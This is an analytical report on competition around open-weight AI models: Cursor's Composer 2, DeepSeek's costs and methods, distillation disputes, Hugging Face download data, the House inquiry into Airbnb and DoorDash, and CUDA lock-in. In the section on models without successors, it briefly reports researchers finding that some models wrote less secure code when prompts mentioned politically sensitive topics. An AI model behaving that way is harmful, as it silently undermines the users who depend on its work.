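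Consumers can't bargain individually, and few will run a large model at home. When OpenAI cut Sol's price in August, the cut applied to software developers and to credits for its agent products, but the prices of its Plus, Pro and Business subscriptions didn't change. Consumers could still gain if cheaper models allow OpenAI and its rivals to offer more for the same fee, or if the makers of other apps pass on their savings.

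## Has open release let new firms reach the frontier?

Buyers can threaten to leave a closed vendor only if someone else keeps producing models good enough to switch to. A new firm can get such a model by adapting weights that another developer has released, training its own model with published methods, or distilling another firm's model. Only adaptation depends directly on open weights. A developer can publish its methods but keep its weights private, as Google did with several early language models, and a new firm can distil a closed model by paying for its answers. So the rise of DeepSeek or Moonshot doesn't by itself show that open weights bring new firms to the frontier.

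### How far Cursor got with Moonshot's weights

Cursor, an American company (legally Anysphere) that makes software for programmers, is the best-known case of adaptation. On 19 March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model that it called "frontier-level". Cursor didn't say in its launch post that Composer 2 was a modified version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. It acknowledged this after users started asking. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor had access to the model via the host Fireworks AI, through an authorised commercial partnership.

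The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion weights. They chose it after testing possible base models for coding knowledge and running costs. They first continued its original training on a large collection of text, mostly code. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The tasks ran in a close copy of Cursor's product, with the same tools its customers use.

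Cursor ran the tests in the table, but the Terminal-Bench score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from a public leaderboard. Scores in parentheses are the developers' own.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, the base | 36.0 | 65.1 (73.0) | 47.3 (50.8) |
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 75.8 (77.8) | 58.0 (65.4) |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 76.8 | 66.5 (75.1) |

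The largest gain is on CursorBench, which Cursor made from its own engineers' work, giving Composer 2 an advantage. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of repairing faulty programs, Composer 2 barely beats the score that Moonshot reported for the unmodified model. The gain on Terminal-Bench is more convincing. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm, ranked the next version, Composer 2.5, third among coding agents and second on cost per task. Composer 2.5 uses the same Kimi weights. Cursor seems to have reached the frontier, or very nearly, in one kind of work, coding.

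Adapting the model took a lot of computing, though. The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* reports that, according to Cursor, 85% of the computing for Composer 2.5 went into additional training. If the other 15% was Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much computing to adapt the model as Moonshot had used to train it. The download still saved Cursor from assembling general training data and repeating Moonshot's failed experiments, and those savings may have been worth more than the computing.

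By April, Cursor described its training as "bottlenecked by compute", and it turned to SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, one of the five frontier developers whose capacity Epoch AI estimated. Their agreement gave SpaceX the option to buy Cursor for $60 billion by the end of the year or pay $10 billion for the collaboration, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceX partners with Cursor on AI training, floats potential $60B acquisition* (2026). Their first joint model, Grok 4.5, came out in July (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*). Cursor (2026) announced on 14 August that SpaceX had completed the purchase, less than five months after Cursor launched Composer 2. The price was $60 billion (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

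Cursor had already decided not to rely only on adapting open models. It wrote in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. Cursor's researchers thought Composer 2 was probably smaller than closed models of similar ability, and a company that adapts an existing model can't easily make it bigger.

Cursor may still have had more to gain from adaptation. Moonshot released the much larger Kimi K3 in July, and Cursor could have adapted that next. But SpaceX offered far more chips, and using a Chinese base model had become politically awkward. In April, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China began an investigation that examined three companies, including Anysphere, which makes Cursor.

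SpaceXAI's acquisition of Cursor left one fewer independent challenger, but it strengthened SpaceXAI, which had the least computing capacity of the five frontier developers. This may have increased competition among the largest firms. Open weights helped Cursor become a serious model developer but didn't give it the means to stay independent.

### Methods that spread from one developer to another

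DeepSeek trained its own base model, V3, and published it in December 2024. The design builds on the transformer, which Google researchers described in 2017, and on earlier work on dividing a model into experts. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains what DeepSeek added. DeepSeek used many small experts, so the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token. Multi-head latent attention compresses the record of earlier text that the model keeps in memory. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with less precise numbers, which saves time and memory.

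DeepSeek's next model, R1, showed how to improve reasoning cheaply. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes training V3's base version by rewarding correct final answers, without showing it how people solve the problems. During training, an early version's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The method, group relative policy optimization, compares several answers to the same question, so it doesn't need a second model to judge them. Huan Sun, a researcher at Ohio State University, said R1 might have inspired almost all the year's work on reinforcement learning in language models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

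Other developers have used DeepSeek's methods. Cursor's Composer 2 is built on Kimi K2.5, so it has the same multi-head latent attention. Cursor also used DeepSeek's software for moving data between chips and a modified version of DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method. Z.ai's GLM-5 uses a later DeepSeek technique for processing long texts. Mistral released Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, a year before DeepSeek released V3, and its Mistral Large 3 of December 2025 closely resembles V3 in design.

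Closed developers can read the same papers. If a method doubles what every chip can do, a firm with a hundred times as many chips as its rival still has a hundred times the effective capacity. The smaller firm benefits more only where a certain level of ability is enough, because the method may let it reach that level for the first time with the chips it has.

Open weights help with this kind of entry indirectly. Outsiders can test whether a model trained with a published method is as good as its developer says, and small open models are convenient for experiments. Cursor, for example, used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to check that more training on code improved the results of later reinforcement learning.

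### What DeepSeek's models cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of use of Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. This figure covers the main training run, an extension to longer texts and the final training stages. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, because it counts only chip hours.

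R1's additional training reportedly cost about $294,000, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives enough detail to reconstruct that figure. DeepSeek used 512 chips for about 198 hours and then for another 80 hours, plus 5,000 chip hours to prepare data. The total is roughly 147,000 chip hours, or $295,000 at $2 per chip hour. This excludes the cost of V3, which accounts for 95% of the two models' combined reported cost, and of preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

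Outside estimates of V3's cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*. Much of the disagreement is probably over which costs to count, because the chip hours DeepSeek reported look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard formulas to predict about 2.5 million hours, close to DeepSeek's figure. The table adds figures from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) and, for Llama, *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025).

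| Model | Developer | Training, million chip hours | Nvidia chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Allen Institute for AI | about 1.4 | H100 |
| gpt-oss 120B | OpenAI | 2.1 | H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 2.8 | H800 |
| Apertus 70B | Swiss public institutions | about 6 | H200 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 30.8 | H100 |

Llama took eleven times as many hours to train as V3, which is plausible given their designs. Llama uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token, eleven times as many as V3 uses, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text.

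Denain and Wu found that final training runs took only 10% to 23% of research computing at three developers other than DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's share was similar, its research computing for V3 cost between $24 million and $56 million. *Olmo 3* (2025) also criticises single dollar figures and gives an example of what they can miss. Testing four settings for one late training stage took 256 chips for 36 hours per setting, or almost 37,000 chip hours in total. That is seven times what DeepSeek reported for all of V3's final stages.

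A newcomer should expect to spend more than $6 million to build a frontier model. But many more firms could afford $56 million than could afford the billions that OpenAI spends on research computing each year.

### How much does distillation explain?

Developers often distil their own models. DeepSeek used a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning and released small models distilled from R1. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

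In February 2026 Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling Claude on an industrial scale, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges. It attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Taboga notes that Moonshot's exchanges concentrated on coding, tool use and agentic reasoning, the areas in which Kimi K3 later had its best reported results. Moonshot has denied covert distillation on an industrial scale, but according to Taboga it has neither confirmed nor denied that such data was used to train K3.

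The Republican chairs of the two House committees went further in November, concluding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies, and the chairs want to restrict the use of those companies' models. The accusations may still be true, but these interests are a reason to ask how much distillation could achieve.

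If we assume that each exchange attributed to Moonshot produced 5,000 tokens, the total would be 17 billion. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion, almost 900 times as many. Distillation on that scale couldn't replace training a base model, but it could supply many worked examples for the later stages, in which a model learns to use tools and finish long tasks.

Taboga gives two reasons to doubt that copying answers is enough for such tasks. First, small errors accumulate. If a model has a 1% chance of departing from its teacher's path at each step, it has about a 10% chance of doing so at least once in 10 steps and about an 87% chance in 200. A model that has only imitated successful work hasn't learned how to recover from errors. Second, closed vendors increasingly hide their models' intermediate reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. A developer can get around the first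 problem by adding reinforcement learning after distillation, though this requires its own computing power and expertise.

There is fairly good evidence that distillation wasn't essential to R1. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used their models' outputs. DeepSeek told reviewers of the R1 paper that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, although the base model's training data included web pages that may contain AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the reviewers, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that other groups' attempts to reproduce the work suggested the method was good enough by itself.

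If open challengers depend heavily on closed leaders, they can follow them but will find it hard to overtake them. They would still limit the price of slightly older models, which are what most buyers need. But they would do little to reduce the power of the few firms that have the newest capabilities first, and those firms could slow the challengers by hiding more of their models' reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts. Benchmarks might also understate the gap between challengers and leaders, because imitation can raise test scores more than it improves performance on long, unfamiliar tasks.

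Open models reduce this dependence somewhat. R1 showed its reasoning and had a permissive licence, so a new firm could learn from it without setting up fake accounts.

### Near-frontier scores without enough chips

Moonshot's Kimi K3 came third on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in July 2026, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On a test of realistic business projects, it came second to Fable 5. On scores alone, Moonshot had become a frontier firm, but it didn't have enough computing capacity to serve everyone who wanted the model and paused new subscriptions soon after the launch.

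Moonshot hadn't posted K3's weights on launch day, so other hosts couldn't yet take the customers it was turning away. Once they can, Moonshot loses some of the revenue it needs to buy or rent more chips, unless it earns licence fees.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 a few days after K3 and took first place on the index. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was about three months behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. A second model that close to the frontier is better evidence than K3 alone that Moonshot's entry will last.

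Access to chips has limited DeepSeek too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes its chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but that bans on shipments of advanced chips were. In 2023, the United States banned sales to China of the H800, the chip DeepSeek used for V3 and R1. The House chairs also say that state funds and subsidised computing help leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses. Newcomers elsewhere may not get such help, so the Chinese companies' success doesn't show that open methods alone are enough to reach the frontier.

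American newcomers can buy the chips if they can raise the money. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in all industries in the first half of 2026, according to PitchBook data in Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

Reflection AI, which two former Google DeepMind researchers founded in 2024, is trying to build open-weight frontier models in the United States. It raised $2 billion in October 2025, with Nvidia among the investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing and infrastructure in less than three weeks.

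Free models may also make investors less willing to fund another developer of base models. A newcomer with the tenth-best model has to compete with better ones that anyone can download, and K3's release hurt the share prices of Z.ai and MiniMax far more than those of the large American firms. A company that adapts models, as Cursor did, needs less money to start and benefits from each new release. The OECD counts a growing number of language model developers, so entry hasn't stopped so far, but very few of these developers can afford to train at the scale of the leaders.

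## Who builds on whose models?

Few developers can afford to train large models, so most others build on models that those few have released. The best records of who builds on whom come from Hugging Face, an American company whose website is the main place to publish and download open models. Many people and organisations publish their own versions there, and more of these are based on Alibaba's Qwen than on any other model family.

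### Five years of downloads

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyses Hugging Face's internal download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Several of the researchers work for Hugging Face. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads.

In the early years a few American companies dominated. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads until late 2022, mostly for small models that sort text and images or prepare them for search. In 2021 the HHI was about 3,000 for developers and 6,000 for countries. (The paper lists these two values in the opposite order, but that must be a slip. An HHI of 6,000 requires one participant with at least 60% of the market, and the three companies barely had that much between them.)

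Downloads became less concentrated after Stable Diffusion came out in 2022 and thousands of people began adapting it to different artistic styles. The share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to over 50%, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the developer of the original. The table shows who published the most popular models, which account for about half of all downloads.

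| Share of downloads, in % | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Unaffiliated users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Universities and non-profits | 14.3 | 13.2 | 14.9 | 14.6 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |

Longpre and colleagues also tracked the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when all participants have equal shares, to 1, when one has everything. They found that concentration fell substantially for models, developers and countries, then began to rise again in 2025.

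The Gini coefficient can be very high in a market that nobody dominates, because it counts all the tiny participants. By the end of July 2026, Hugging Face had 2.96 million model repositories (the pages that hold a model's files), and 1.5% of them accounted for 99.2% of downloads, according to 腾讯科技's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's *State of Open Models: Summer 2026*. That gives a Gini coefficient of at least 0.98, mainly because most uploads attract almost no users. But that 1.5% is about 44,000 repositories, and if they had equal shares of downloads, the HHI would be close to zero.

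The rise in 2025 came from China. Among models less than a year old, DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads. Chinese developers as a whole had 17.1%, American developers had 15.8%, and unaffiliated users and international online groups, which the data doesn't assign to a country, had well over half. Longpre and colleagues warn that DeepSeek and Qwen may consolidate market power again. They suspect a cycle in which a new technology first spreads power among many developers, then the leaders of the next wave concentrate it again.

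Concentration was still low, though. The ten largest developers' shares of these newer models, from 16.4% down to 2.2%, give an HHI of about 460 to 570. This calculation attributes downloads to whoever uploaded the file, and the largest uploader, lmstudio-community, mainly converts other developers' models into more efficient formats. Together with two similar groups, it had nearly a quarter of downloads. In the extreme case where all three uploaded only Qwen models, attributing their downloads to Qwen would raise the HHI to about 1,000, barely enough to count as moderate concentration.

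### What downloads leave out

Download counts don't reliably show how much a model is used. A company can download a model once and run it for millions of customers, while a test program may download the same file every day without putting the model to practical use. vLLM, a popular program for running models, automatically downloads an old Meta model, OPT-125M, as part of its own testing. Longpre and colleagues try to exclude such traffic by counting only downloads of models less than a year old, but they still call downloads a proxy at best.

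Downloads are also a poor guide to the large models that compete with closed ones. Among models whose size is known, those with fewer than a billion weights account for 83% of downloads, and those with more than 100 billion account for 1%. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by mid-August, although open models released that year were already doing much of the work on OpenRouter and Vercel.

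Counts from different sources are hard to compare. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives Hugging Face's figures for 2026 up to the summer: about 2,045 million downloads for Qwen, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Qwen's total for part of one year nearly equals the total Longpre and colleagues found for all models over five years. Use has grown, but much of the difference probably comes from the study's stricter counting. The Hugging Face figures also exclude ModelScope, a Chinese site that hosts the same models.

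Estimates of the Chinese share of downloads also differ. Hugging Face's spring 2026 report put it at 41%, according to 龙's *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, compared with 17.1% in the earlier study. Part of the gap is presumably real growth, and part may come from how each study treats uploads without a known nationality.

Still, Qwen's lead over Google and Meta in 2026 is so large that differences in counting are unlikely to explain all of it. The warning about consolidation looks better founded for Qwen than it did in 2025. DeepSeek matters most on OpenRouter, where it has the largest share of tokens, so which open developer looks dominant depends on whether one counts files or tokens.

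### Family trees

Counting derivative models comes closer to measuring who builds on whom. People who upload a model to Hugging Face can name its parent, the model it was built from, on its information page, or model card. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg used these cards and other metadata to study family trees among 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). They found long lines of descent in some families, with people fine-tuning models that others had already fine-tuned.

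They also found, unexpectedly, that licences tend to become more permissive from a parent model to the models derived from it. Developers don't necessarily lose control as a family grows, though. If the parent's licence restricts commercial use, someone who puts a looser licence on a derivative may be promising rights they don't have.

By the summer of 2026, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's models, Constellation Research reported. The Qwen count was 2.6 times the count for all of Meta's models, and people were adding about 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. Hugging Face's autumn report put the Qwen total above 170,000, a figure consistent with that pace, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026). But Alibaba told Fortune (2026) in August that there were more than 300,000, about double Hugging Face's count at the time.

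It is hard to tell how often parentage is missing. Longpre and colleagues hired annotators to record details such as ancestry for 2,875 popular models because Hugging Face's metadata often lacks them. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* gives a rough indication, reporting over 113,000 models that used Qwen as their base and over 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag. If all the tagged models were derivatives, more than four in ten would be missing from the narrower count. That share is probably too high because people can use a tag loosely, but other derivatives may have neither a tag nor a named parent.

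Researchers are trying to fill such gaps by examining the models themselves. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) treats a family as a tree in which every model except the original has exactly one parent, and assumes that no intermediate model is missing. These assumptions don't always hold, because some people merge two models into one and companies often keep their derivatives private. Cursor's Composer 2, for instance, descends from Kimi K2.5, but a count of public derivatives would miss it.

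The totals also mix very different kinds of work. A full fine-tune produces a complete new set of weights. An adapter is a small file of extra weights that works only with the original model. A quantised copy stores the original weights less precisely to save memory. A dataset called *hf derivatives monthly*, which seems to be slightly older than the summer report, separates these kinds of work.

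| Developer of the original | All derivatives | Full fine-tunes | Adapters | Quantised copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 134,553 | 28,908 | 94,320 | 9,564 |
| Google | 74,703 | 32,433 | 38,865 | 3,187 |
| Meta, two accounts | 52,934 | 33,112 | 14,849 | 4,028 |
| Black Forest Labs | 38,823 | 812 | 37,779 | 211 |
| OpenAI | 16,596 | 12,304 | 3,592 | 672 |

Google and Meta each have more full fine-tunes than Qwen, so Qwen's lead comes almost entirely from adapters. Adapters take relatively little compute to make, and many are probably experiments. Across Hugging Face, 85.6% of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. If Qwen's derivatives follow the same pattern, about 22,000 of the 151,448 have reached 200 downloads. But the totals for Google and Meta include derivatives of hundreds of models, many of them presumably old, so those totals may exaggerate how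 many people build on either company's models today.

American organisations' dependence on Chinese models is clearer among the largest models. In the first seven months of 2026, most of the open models they released with more than 100 billion weights were versions of Chinese models, according to a summary by Tencent Technology (腾讯科技). Some were fine-tuned, and others were quantised or converted for particular chips. AMD uploaded many conversions but no original model of that size. The American originals included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series, Arcee AI's Trinity-Large and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling. Meta's Muse Spark Open followed in October.

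AMD converts popular models so that they run well on its chips, and it can convert another developer's model next month. A company that has spent months fine-tuning a Chinese model for its customers would lose more by switching, so it might depend on the model's developer in a way that AMD doesn't.

### What Airbnb and DoorDash told Congress

The most detailed evidence from inside such companies comes from the investigation by two US House committees, whose Republican chairs published their report on 20 November 2026. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which owns Cursor, in April and added the food delivery company DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed committee staff.

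Airbnb runs adapted Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarizes roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The lawmakers' committees acknowledged that running the models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China.

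DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company had deployed 25 Chinese model families, counting every family on which it had spent at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). All 25 together could have cost as little as $125,000, so the count alone doesn't show heavy dependence. DoorDash estimated that it would need up to six months to replace one model that was part of a larger system. It could move most of its other uses to different models almost immediately.

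Airbnb and DoorDash said they had never paid a Chinese model developer and had no commercial agreement with one. They pay for computing instead, so a count of spending on model developers would miss Airbnb's use of Alibaba's models. Airbnb's case shows that the private use missing from marketplace data can be substantial, but two companies are too few to show how common it is.

The committees had a political purpose. Their chairs want Washington to support American open models and restrict Chinese ones, and they chose the three companies as illustrations, not as a representative sample. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) announced the findings under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. China's state-run press had its own interest. In August, Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash*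 (2026) quoted Chinese industry experts who called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

The companies' answers are still useful, because the chairs didn't invent them and some don't support the chairs' case. DoorDash had an obvious reason to tell Congress that it could easily stop using Chinese models, so its estimate for most uses may be optimistic. It had much less reason to exaggerate the six-month figure.

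The chairs compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models could be worse, since people can adapt them, rename them and put them into other products without disclosing their origin. The gaps in Hugging Face's records support the claim that models are hard to trace. DoorDash's answers weaken the claim that they are costly to remove, at least for a company that knows which models it has. The chairs propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would help other companies find out which models they have.

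### A model without a successor

The more a company would lose if a supplier stopped cooperating, the more it depends on that supplier. A closed vendor can raise the price of a model, withdraw it or refuse a customer. 龙 reports that Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, has said a technology company wouldn't want to hand its core abilities to a closed service it can't control. Delangue's business gains when companies choose open models, but buyers have had reason to worry. Telnyx lost its cheap subscriptions when Anthropic changed the rules, and Claude Fable 5 was unavailable for three weeks because of export controls, which were not Anthropic's decision.

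Alibaba can't withdraw an open model that Airbnb already has; it can only withhold the next one. Suppose a model saves a company $1 million a month and takes six months to replace. If the model is closed and the vendor withdraws it with a month's notice, the company loses five months of savings, or $5 million. If the model is open and the developer withholds a successor that would have saved $1.2 million a month, the company still saves $1 million a month and misses only the extra $200,000. That adds up to $1.2 million over the six months it needs to switch to another developer's equally good model, and the company can choose when to start switching.

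The right to keep an old model also limits what a developer can charge for a new one. In the next example, values are per year and every model costs the same to run.

- A customer's present model is worth 80, and its developer offers a successor worth 90.
- A rival's model is worth 88, but switching to it costs 15, so leaving is worth 73.
- If the customer can keep the present model, it will pay at most 10 for the successor.
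- If the developer can withdraw the present model, the customer will pay up to 17.

If switching cost only 5, leaving would be worth 83, and the customer would pay at most 7 in either case. Permanent copies therefore protect a customer most when switching is hard, as it would be for DoorDash with the one model that takes six months to replace. Competition between developers already provides most of the protection for DoorDash's other uses.

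How long a downloaded model stays useful depends on the job. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks open models can complete doubles about every 3.9 months. If that continues, the best open model a year from now will handle tasks about eight times as long as today's best can. A model that summarises support calls well today will still do so in a year, and Airbnb might not notice that it had missed three releases. Cursor couldn't wait that long, because programmers would move to a competitor with a better model. The same open model can therefore leave one company nearly independent of its developer and another dependent on each new release.

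Users of open weights also take on work that a closed vendor would otherwise do. A closed vendor that finds a fault in its model can correct it for every customer at once. Users of open weights each have to replace or retrain their own copy, and someone who built on a derivative may not even know that the fault applies to them. The chairs cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the instructions mentioned politically sensitive topics. Users can test for such behaviour and try to train it out, but they first have to know which model they have.

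Few users could build a model's successor themselves, and developers are disclosing less of the training data they would need. In the sample Longpre and colleagues examined, models with available training data accounted for 79.3% of downloads up to 2022 and 39.8% in 2025. A user who can't get the next version from the model's current developer will almost always have to switch to another developer's model.

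The supply of alternatives is therefore more important than a company's ability to keep its model files. DoorDash could probably replace most Qwen models with models from DeepSeek or Moonshot, so no single Chinese developer has much power over it. But the Chinese government could restrict all of these developers at once, and the highest-ranked American open model was only tenth in the ranking the committees reviewed, behind six Chinese models. After such a restriction, DoorDash's 25 model families would keep working while the company looked for replacements elsewhere.

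Under the chairs' proposal for an American ban, a federal contractor would normally have to stop using a Chinese model for government work, even if it had downloaded the model for free and could run it indefinitely. The Chinese developers cannot force a contractor to stop using a model it has downloaded.

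## Who controls the tools needed to run open models?

The Chinese models DoorDash uses would keep working without their developers, but only because DoorDash also has the software and chips to run them. To run an open model, someone has to download its weights, load them and turn them into instructions for a particular chip. A company that controls one of the tools for these steps could have power over the users of every open model, whoever trained it.

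### From download to output

Most people download open models from a hub, a website like Hugging Face. The file format determines how the weights are arranged and what else the file contains, such as the list of tokens the model uses. A framework supplies the mathematical operations that make up a model. An inference program loads the weights, groups requests from many users and produces the output token by token. Hardware libraries turn each operation into instructions for the chip, which does the arithmetic.

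The times in the table are rough estimates for a competent engineering team that has to replace a component without notice.

| Step | Common choice | Who controls it | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub | Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which Nvidia has agreed to buy | ModelScope or the developer's own site | Hours, for a popular model |
| File format | GGUF | llama.cpp's core team, now at Hugging Face | Another format, using a converter | Days to weeks |
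| Framework | PyTorch | A foundation; Meta employs leading engineers | A copy of the code, or Google's JAX | Almost none for a copy, months for JAX |
| Inference program | vLLM, SGLang or llama.cpp | Each program's maintainers | One of the others | Days to weeks |
| Hardware libraries | CUDA | Nvidia | AMD's ROCm or Google's software | Days to many months |
| Chip | Nvidia's | Nvidia | Chips from AMD, Google, Huawei or Apple | Days for a few, a year or more for a large fleet |

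Inference programs are fairly easy to replace because several good ones compete. vLLM and SGLang are both open source and serve large models in data centres. The PyTorch Foundation hosts vLLM, while the company RadixArk helps maintain SGLang, which has over 1,700 contributors and runs on hundreds of thousands of chips, according to LMSYS (2026). On a laptop, llama.cpp can replace the tools in several rows of the table. It has its own code for the mathematical operations, so it doesn't need PyTorch, and it can run on an ordinary processor without CUDA.

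Whether a popular component is a chokepoint depends on how much users would lose if its owner closed it, raised its price or favoured its own products. Suppose a host earns $10,000 a day from an open model and would lose that income while replacing a component. If the replacement took three days, the component's owner could demand at most about $30,000 before the host preferred to leave, so the component would be only a popular default. If it took 200 days, the owner could demand up to $2 million, and the component would be a chokepoint. The supply of alternatives also matters. One host can move to AMD's chips quite quickly, but there wouldn't be enough of them if every host tried at once.

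### Why code written for CUDA is costly to move

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. It includes a compiler, which turns a program into instructions the chip can follow, and libraries of ready-made routines for jobs like multiplying large tables of numbers or moving data between chips. It also has tools for finding the slow parts of a program. CUDA is free, but it works only on Nvidia's chips.

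Programmers use CUDA to write kernels, small programs that thousands of threads run at once on different pieces of the data. A kernel that multiplies two large tables splits them into tiles, copies the tiles from the chip's large, slow memory into its small, fast memory, and multiplies them there. The best tile size depends on the chip's memory and on how its threads work together. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) explains that AMD's earlier AI chips used groups of 64, while its new MI455X uses groups of 32. The article was written for SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm that also tests AMD's software and reports faults to the company.

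Translating the names of CUDA's functions is the easy part. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) describes how AMD and the Chinese chip maker Moore Threads do this for llama.cpp. Both companies' programming systems closely mirror CUDA, so a short file can replace Nvidia's functions with theirs during compilation.

The translated kernel may still run slowly, which can cancel out the saving from a cheaper chip. Suppose an Nvidia chip rents for $5 an hour and an AMD chip with the same theoretical speed rents for $3. If the software runs half as fast on the AMD chip, a job that takes an hour on the Nvidia chip costs $6 on the AMD one. At 80% of the speed, it costs $3.75.

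A model moved to different chips can also give wrong answers. Shan and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 on AMD chips using SGLang and tested it on school mathematics problems. It normally scored about 94%, but in one configuration it scored about 80% when handling 64 simultaneous requests. An earlier version of the fault, which AMD fixed in June, had produced fluent text that scored zero. A host that changes chips therefore has to repeat its tests for each combination of model, number format and machine layout it plans to sell.

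### How far rivals have weakened CUDA

Compilers can do some of the work of adapting kernels. In Triton, a language that OpenAI published, a programmer describes what should happen to each block of data, and the compiler works out the details for a particular chip. PyTorch can also generate Triton code automatically. Patel (2023) argued in *How Nvidia's CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking* that these two developments were disrupting Nvidia's position.

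The forecast was right about the direction but too early. In *State of PyTorch Hardware Acceleration*, Tunguz (2026) concluded in May that PyTorch works on several makes of chip but is still "CUDA-first" in practice. He rated Nvidia's platform "high" for maturity, compilation, available kernels and debugging, and AMD's "medium" for all four. These ratings are one expert's judgments, not measurements, but he also points out that new techniques tend to reach Nvidia's chips first, and that PyTorch can use Nvidia's own code generators as well as Triton. Triton made it easier to write code for several chips but did not make that code equally fast on all of them.

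AMD has made the most progress on models that fit on a single machine. SemiAnalysis once gave it no chance of catching up with Nvidia in AI chips, but now gives it a "great chance" if it solves problems with manufacturing and testing. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's current chips match Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax's M3 model. AMD is further behind in spreading one model across many machines, which the largest hosts do to lower their costs. Open software could do this on Nvidia's chips from early 2024, while AMD's first public recipes for it came out in January 2026. AMD's engineers also have too few chips to test on. Even after planned additions, they will have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers have.

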